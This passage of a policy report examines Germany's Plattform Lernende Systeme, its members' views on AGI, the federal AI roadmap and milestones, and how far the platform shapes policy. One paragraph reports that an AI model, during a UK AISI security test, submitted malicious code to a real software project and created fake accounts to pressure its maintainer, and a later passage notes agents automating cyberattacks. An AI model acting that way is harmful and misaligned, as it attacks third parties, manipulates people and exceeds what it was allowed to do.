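Two members give their personal views. Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, argues that scaling alone will not lead to AGI. He says AI systems lack common sense, do not think logically, fail in unfamiliar situations and consume enormous resources. He wants researchers to draw on cognitive science and to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logical steps.

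Part of this is now out of date. In November 2026 AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. In the same month the AI company Anthropic published new cryptography results that one of its models had found, with computer-checked proofs, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Systems that can do this can carry out long chains of logical argument, and they do not always fail at new problems.

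Kersting's claim about scaling is harder to judge, because the strongest systems are no longer simply larger versions of older ones. In the 2025 progress report, Volker Tresp, who leads the platform's group on the technology, describes models that appear to put forward hypotheses, reject them and try new approaches. A model paired with a separate logical program that checks its proofs comes close to the combination Kersting recommends. But success in mathematics is weak evidence of common sense, and it does not resolve his complaint about resources.

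Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen, writes more about AI's dangers than its abilities. She considers AI more than a tool but less than a human subject, and concludes that a superintelligence intent on destroying humanity is unlikely. She sees the real dangers as the power AI gives to a few people and the lack of predictability and control, which she considers inherent in the technology. She also regrets that AI is taking over work that people do well and enjoy, and would rather see it used on problems that still lack good solutions.

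The progress in mathematics doesn't refute any of this, and it makes her concern about power more pressing, since whoever controls the most capable systems gains more from them. Her reassurance about superintelligence is weaker, because a system can do great damage without aiming to destroy anyone if it pursues a task by means that its operators did not foresee and cannot stop. She warns about this loss of control herself.

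In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the model had internet access during the test and ran without its cyber safeguards.

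## 2025 to 2026: the federal AI roadmap and the platform's influence on policy

Dorothee Bär became research minister and co-chair of the platform in May 2025. In July the federal government adopted the High-Tech Agenda Germany, its programme for research and innovation, with AI as one of six key technologies. The main goal for AI is to generate ten per cent of Germany's economic output by 2030. In her greeting in the platform's 2025 progress report, Bär wrote that the platform helps by bringing together people and knowledge, and above all by judging AI ethically and questioning it where necessary. The steering committee met with her twice about the High-Tech Agenda, and these meetings dealt more with the economy than with ethics.

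### The 16th meeting

The committee held its 16th meeting in Berlin, after the platform's conference of 30 September 2025. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, members told Bär that ambitious goals need clear, measurable indicators and that the government must manage the agenda across ministries. Coordination matters because the research ministry controls only part of what AI developers need, while the health ministry, for example, is in charge of most rules on patient data. The discussion also produced a proposal to involve the platform more closely in the agenda, as a mediator on liability, data use and public acceptance.

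Björn Heismann of the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers said the double regulation of medical devices burdens smaller firms. He recommended real-world laboratories, where companies can test AI in practice and bring it to market sooner. Members agreed that regulation and innovation "must be rebalanced", and asked for better health data and clear standards for anonymising it. No patients' organisation has a seat on the committee to argue for stricter checks.

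Jessica Heesen, the ethicist who co-wrote the certification papers, said the debate about artificial general intelligence can distract from questions that already arise, such as liability and the power of large technology companies. Members agreed that speculation about superintelligence should not draw attention away from real developments. However, what counts as speculation changes quickly, and at its next meeting the committee heard that AI agents could automate cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale.

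### The AI roadmap

The government worked out the details of its AI plans between autumn 2025 and May 2026, in talks with researchers, companies, the federal states and civil society. The resulting roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), sets 25 milestones under four goals. The platform counts 27 packages of measures to reach them, but the May version lists 29 under separate headings.

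| Goal | Selected milestones | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Value creation | At least 100 examples of AI put to practical use | 2028 |
| | More than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers use AI in their core processes | 2029 |
| | 4,000 German AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025 | 2030 |
| Capacity | An AI gigafactory (a very large computing centre) operates in Germany | 2028 |
| | Germany has at least four times its present computing capacity for AI and supercomputing | 2030 |
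| Innovation | At least three European laboratories develop frontier AI, the most advanced kind | 2028 |
| | At least three AI systems for particular fields | 2029 |
| Health care | More than 70 per cent of institutions use AI for their documentation | 2028 |
| | Developers of medical AI receive templates for conformity assessment | 2029 |

The committee had asked for measurable targets, and about a third of the roadmap's milestones include a number. Others are verifiable events, such as the opening of the gigafactory, and a few are vague, such as "substantially" more German AI products. All federal measures depend on available budget funds.

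No milestone measures the ten per cent goal, and its meaning is unclear. The roadmap refers to output earned on the basis of AI, while Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in the High-Tech Agenda Germany*, a web page that explains the plan to the public, includes output "supported by" AI. On the wider reading, a factory that uses AI to schedule its machines might count all its production, which would make the goal much easier to reach. The goal is very ambitious on a narrower reading, because the highest estimate the roadmap cites for AI's potential value added in Germany is €440 billion in 2034, roughly a tenth of the country's present output.

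In *One Year of Germany's Hightech Agenda*, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) criticises many of the wider agenda's proposals as too vague and not geared enough to small and medium-sized firms.

### The 17th meeting

The committee discussed the finished roadmap with Bär on 22 June 2026. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, members asked the government to carry it out consistently, to adapt funding to the speed of AI development and to expand the frontier laboratories. They also raised its effects on work and sustainability, and how to explain it to the public.

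Claudia Eckert, the other co-chair, asked the government to consider early on how the measures depend on one another. On the current dates, for example, companies would need the conformity assessment templates for medical AI before receiving them. The templates are due in 2029, but under the provisional EU agreement of May 2026, the AI Act's duties for medical devices take effect in August 2028.

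Susanne Boll, a computer scientist in Oldenburg who co-heads the working group on business models, described the economic potential of generative and agentic AI. She said Germany lags behind its competitors in private AI investment and in founding AI companies. Small and medium-sized firms account for almost half of economic output, but relatively few use AI on a large scale. If that is right, small manufacturers have about three years to make a very large change in order to meet their milestone.

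In response, members proposed regional networks, practical examples, access to computing power and closer cooperation between researchers and companies. The platform is to analyse what makes AI succeed in key industries. This could help firms that don't know where to start, but it does little about the shortage of private capital.

Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a computer security researcher in Darmstadt, spoke about agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said AI improves defences against cyberattacks but also creates new ways to attack. Agents could automate attacks and greatly increase their number, because they can find and exploit weaknesses without a person directing each step. Control also becomes more important as companies and authorities build AI into critical infrastructure. A month later, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model attacked a real software project.

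The committee wanted research and public communication to address these risks more clearly, and stressed the need for specialists who can build and assess AI securely. The government plans to develop agent-based systems in the frontier laboratories and to promote AI in local administration through an "Agentic AI Hub", but none of the roadmap's 25 milestones addresses the risks of agents. The platform announced no paper mainly about agentic AI between the 16th meeting and May 2026.

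### The papers of 2026

*Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* (Houdeau, Peissner et al., 2026), a white paper on generative AI in companies, is the 2026 paper closest to the government's economic goals. Its 18 authors include the heads of the working groups on work and on IT security. The paper derives strategies for companies from the technology's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and gives practical examples, including one on software development. Co-author Andrea Martin of IBM told Plattform Lernende Systeme that companies adopt generative AI mainly to become more efficient, but find it hard to keep systems secure and in line with their values.

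The working groups still take up subjects that have little to do with the roadmap and do not serve the government's growth targets, such as children's use of AI. A later white paper on this subject points out that even primary school children use chatbots, learning apps and digital toys, often long before they can judge the technology. It calls for legal rules, better education and child-friendly design. In an interview about the subject, Klaus Heine, a professor of law and economics in Rotterdam, warned that the risk of addiction is far greater for children than for adults.

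A discussion paper on city traffic, published shortly before these two, argues that AI will not reduce congestion or emissions unless a city first sets clear goals and ways to measure them. The committee had given the minister much the same advice about the High-Tech Agenda.

After the June meeting, the platform helped organise a discussion evening in Kiel on 2 July, where companies, trade associations, researchers and social partners talked about using AI in regional businesses (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

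### Named, heard or followed

Showing that the platform changed a decision requires identifying a proposal that the government adopted and probably would not have adopted without the platform. A mention in an official document or a conversation between its members and a minister is not enough, because the government may still not have followed their advice.

According to a Bundestag paper, the 2018 coalition agreement provided for a national AI research consortium to grow out of Plattform Lernende Systeme. By July of that year, however, the government planned to form the consortium by linking research centres, according to the platform's *Platform supports German Federal Government’s AI strategy*. The government now wanted the platform to help politicians, researchers and companies exchange views with the public.

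In the same month, the federal government published the main points of its planned AI strategy (Bundesregierung, 2018). It said that they built partly on the recommendations of the expert group on autonomous systems, which had proposed the platform. This is a clear sign of influence, but the recommendations predate the platform.

Members of the platform then helped draft the strategy. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *The German federal government's AI strategy*, 19 of them were among about 140 experts who advised the government in six forums. The platform calls this "a major contribution". Their participation shows that the government heard them, but not which of their suggestions it accepted.

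Later government documents mostly mention the platform for its services. The Bundesregierung (2019) noted that the platform looked after the online map of AI applications that two ministries had launched. In its update of the strategy, the Bundesregierung (2020) said the platform analyses the use of AI and makes recommendations based on its results. The government also promised to work with the platform on examples of good practice for companies, and linked to a study on the platform's website about AI in higher education.

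The update gives other advisers more credit than it gives the platform. The government wrote that it had used ideas from the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI in every field of the strategy. Its review of recent advice also lists the Data Ethics Commission's 75 recommendations, but not the platform's certification papers. The second paper had appeared only a month earlier, which may explain its absence.

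Parliamentary papers mention the platform mainly as background. One Bundestag paper from 2018 mentions it as a place where experts discuss AI. *Zur Forschungsförderung Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2018), an overview by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), has a section on the platform alongside other forms of support for AI research. Neither paper is evidence that the platform changed a vote or a law.

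The 2026 roadmap does not name the platform, although Bär's own ministry published it and it mentions dozens of other research centres, networks and regional initiatives. It also calls for 100 practical examples, the kind of work that the government promised in 2020 to do with the platform.

Health care is the best recent case for the platform's influence, although the roadmap's health measures could well have come about without it. At the 16th meeting, committee members asked for better health data, standards for anonymity and real-world laboratories, and the roadmap includes milestones on all three. It also describes health care as a new, fourth goal. The committee may have strengthened the case for these measures, but the agenda already included plans for AI in medicine when the committee met, and the health ministry, which is responsible for all eight health milestones, is not represented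 on the committee.

It is also hard to attribute any effect to the committee's call for measurable targets, because the government was already planning a structured process for the roadmaps when members made the call. Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *The High-Tech Agenda Germany* says that the Expert Commission on Research and Innovation, another advisory body, had recommended this process.

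The evidence that the platform influenced Brussels is weaker still. Brücklmeier (2025) announced in *KI & WIR* that the EU director Lucilla Sioli would speak at the platform's 2025 conference, which is evidence of contact with the Commission but not of an effect on its decisions. The AI Act resembles the criticality levels, but that does not prove influence, since the Commission's risk-based approach came first and the EU kept the list that the platform's members had criticised.

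Some influence may pass through individual members. Frauke Rostalski, a law professor in Cologne who co-heads the platform's subgroup on law and ethics, also belongs to the German Ethics Council. She can carry arguments between the two bodies, though her membership alone does not show that she has. In the other direction, the idea of criticality reached the platform partly through the Data Ethics Commission.

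### Does the platform shape policy or explain it?

The main argument that the platform matters is based on who meets there. A minister can hear an industry researcher and an ethicist at the same meeting, and in the working groups union officials write papers with people from the companies whose staff they represent. These talks can reveal objections early and lead to compromises that no official document credits to the platform, but little of this becomes public. The electrical industry association ZVEI published its recommendations on the roadmap, so outsiders can compare them with later versions of the roadmap. The steering committee's requests are known from short press reports, where it is rarely clear who asked for what.

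There is firmer evidence that the platform mainly explains and promotes existing policy. The government had set the ten per cent goal before the 16th meeting and published the roadmap before the 17th. The platform then presented both on a public web page, describing the government's aims in detail without questioning whether they are realistic. The ministry appoints and co-chairs the committee, so it has little reason to expect strong opposition there. The platform's work is still useful, since small firms need clear explanations of what the state offers them. But the platform has had more visible influence on how the government presents its AI policy than on what the policy contains.
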